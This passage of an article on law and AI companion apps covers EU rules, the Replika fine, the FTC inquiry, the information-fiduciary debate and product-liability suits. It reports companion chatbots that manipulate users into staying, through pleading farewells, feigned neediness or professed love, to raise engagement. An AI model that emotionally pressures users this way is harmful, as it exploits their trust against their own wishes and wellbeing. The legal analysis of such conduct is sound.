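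Article 5 therefore seems best suited to extreme cases. For everyday clinginess, the EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices may be more useful, because it does not require significant harm. A regulator would need to show that a misleading or aggressive practice was likely to make an average consumer make a commercial decision she would not otherwise have made. That test fits a plea to renew a subscription well, but it fits a plea to stay for another minute less clearly.

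### Investigations and penalties so far

Article 50 has applied for only four months, so there has been little time to enforce it. Authorities have also used older laws against companion apps. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million under the EU's privacy law. It found that the company had processed users' data without a proper legal basis and had failed to verify their ages. Privacy law applies when users confide information to an app, and the authority could fine Luka without proving that Replika had manipulated anyone.

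In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from users' engagement and what they do with personal information. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, and they do not accuse any company of breaking the law. But the FTC asked for the kind of internal records that would show whether a company chose its chatbot's farewells to keep people chatting.

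### Should AI companies owe their users loyalty?

Article 5 makes the regulator prove harm. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, starts instead from the relationship between a company and its users. His *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) compares online companies with doctors and lawyers. A client tells her lawyer private things and has to depend on work she can't easily judge. The law therefore treats the lawyer as a fiduciary, someone who must act with care, keep confidences and not use the client's trust against her.

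Balkin argues that companies that invite people's trust and collect their secrets should owe them duties like a doctor's, but narrower. He has since extended the idea to businesses that use robots and algorithms. The proposal fits companion apps especially well, since their makers advertise them as friends. It also matches Danaher's view that a company selling friendship takes on a friend's duties of loyalty.

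Under a duty of loyalty, the woman in the example might only have to prove that the company knew she wanted to leave and worked against her wish for its own gain, because courts can often make a disloyal fiduciary give up its profits even if the client lost nothing. Balkin also thinks that the duties should follow the data when a company passes it on, which would have mattered to Character.AI's users when their chats were put up for sale.

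Lina Khan and David Pozen set out the main objections in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Company directors already owe loyalty to their shareholders, who may gain from practices that harm users. Unlike a doctor, who doesn't normally earn more by keeping patients ill, a business funded by advertising earns more by keeping people online. Khan and Pozen doubt that a vague duty can overcome that conflict, and fear that such a duty would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as restricting the business model or breaking up dominant firms.

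Balkin replies that directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a legal duty to users would come first. That resolves the formal conflict between the two duties, but how much of the business model would survive depends on what loyalty forbids. A ban on any design that prolongs use for profit would amount to the restriction that Khan and Pozen want, while a ban on only gross betrayal might still allow farewells that pressure users to stay.

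It is also unclear what loyalty requires when a user's wishes and interests differ. A user might ask her AI companion to act jealous and needy, and enjoy it, while seeing less and less of her friends. A human fiduciary has professional rules and colleagues to consult in hard cases. The makers of companion apps have little of either, though the IEEE's recommendations on fiduciary responsibility could be a start.

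### Liability for a defective companion

Product liability lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. Under the European rules that Aroyo and colleagues describe, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. They note that a manufacturer that stresses safety and trust may raise those expectations, and so increase its own risk of liability. By the same logic, a company that advertises its product as a caring friend might have to meet a higher standard than one that sells a text generator, and could owe compensation if its trust cues were false.

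People who trust a machine too much can also be held liable. Aroyo and colleagues give the example of Belgium, where drivers must be able to control their vehicle at all times, so someone who trusts an automated car and stops watching the road may be at fault. The researchers think it is unrealistic to expect a driver to take over within a second, and that requiring this would remove much of the technology's benefit.

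A new EU directive on product liability is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and medically recognised psychological damage as harm. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. The Commission confirms that the AI Act's bans do not prevent such claims. The woman who lost her job could not claim for the wasted evenings or the lost salary alone, but she might have a case if a doctor had diagnosed depression.

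American courts have begun to consider similar claims. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with a lawsuit over the death of her teenage son, who had used Character.AI. The judge treated the app as a product for her claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design had caused his death. McStay reports that other families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's design contributed to suicides.

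One objection to product liability for chatbots is that their words are speech or advice, which courts shouldn't treat like a faulty brake. A claim about design partly avoids this objection, because a company can change how its chatbot responds to a goodbye without banning any opinion. Another objection is that liability might lead companies to protect themselves at their users' expense. Ending every conversation in which someone mentions suicide would reduce a company's legal risk, but it could leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to.

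The threat of lawsuits may not improve design much. Aroyo and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether liability makes companies more careful. A company could also fill its app with warnings, hoping to lower what users are entitled to expect, and still let the chatbot tell them that it loves them.
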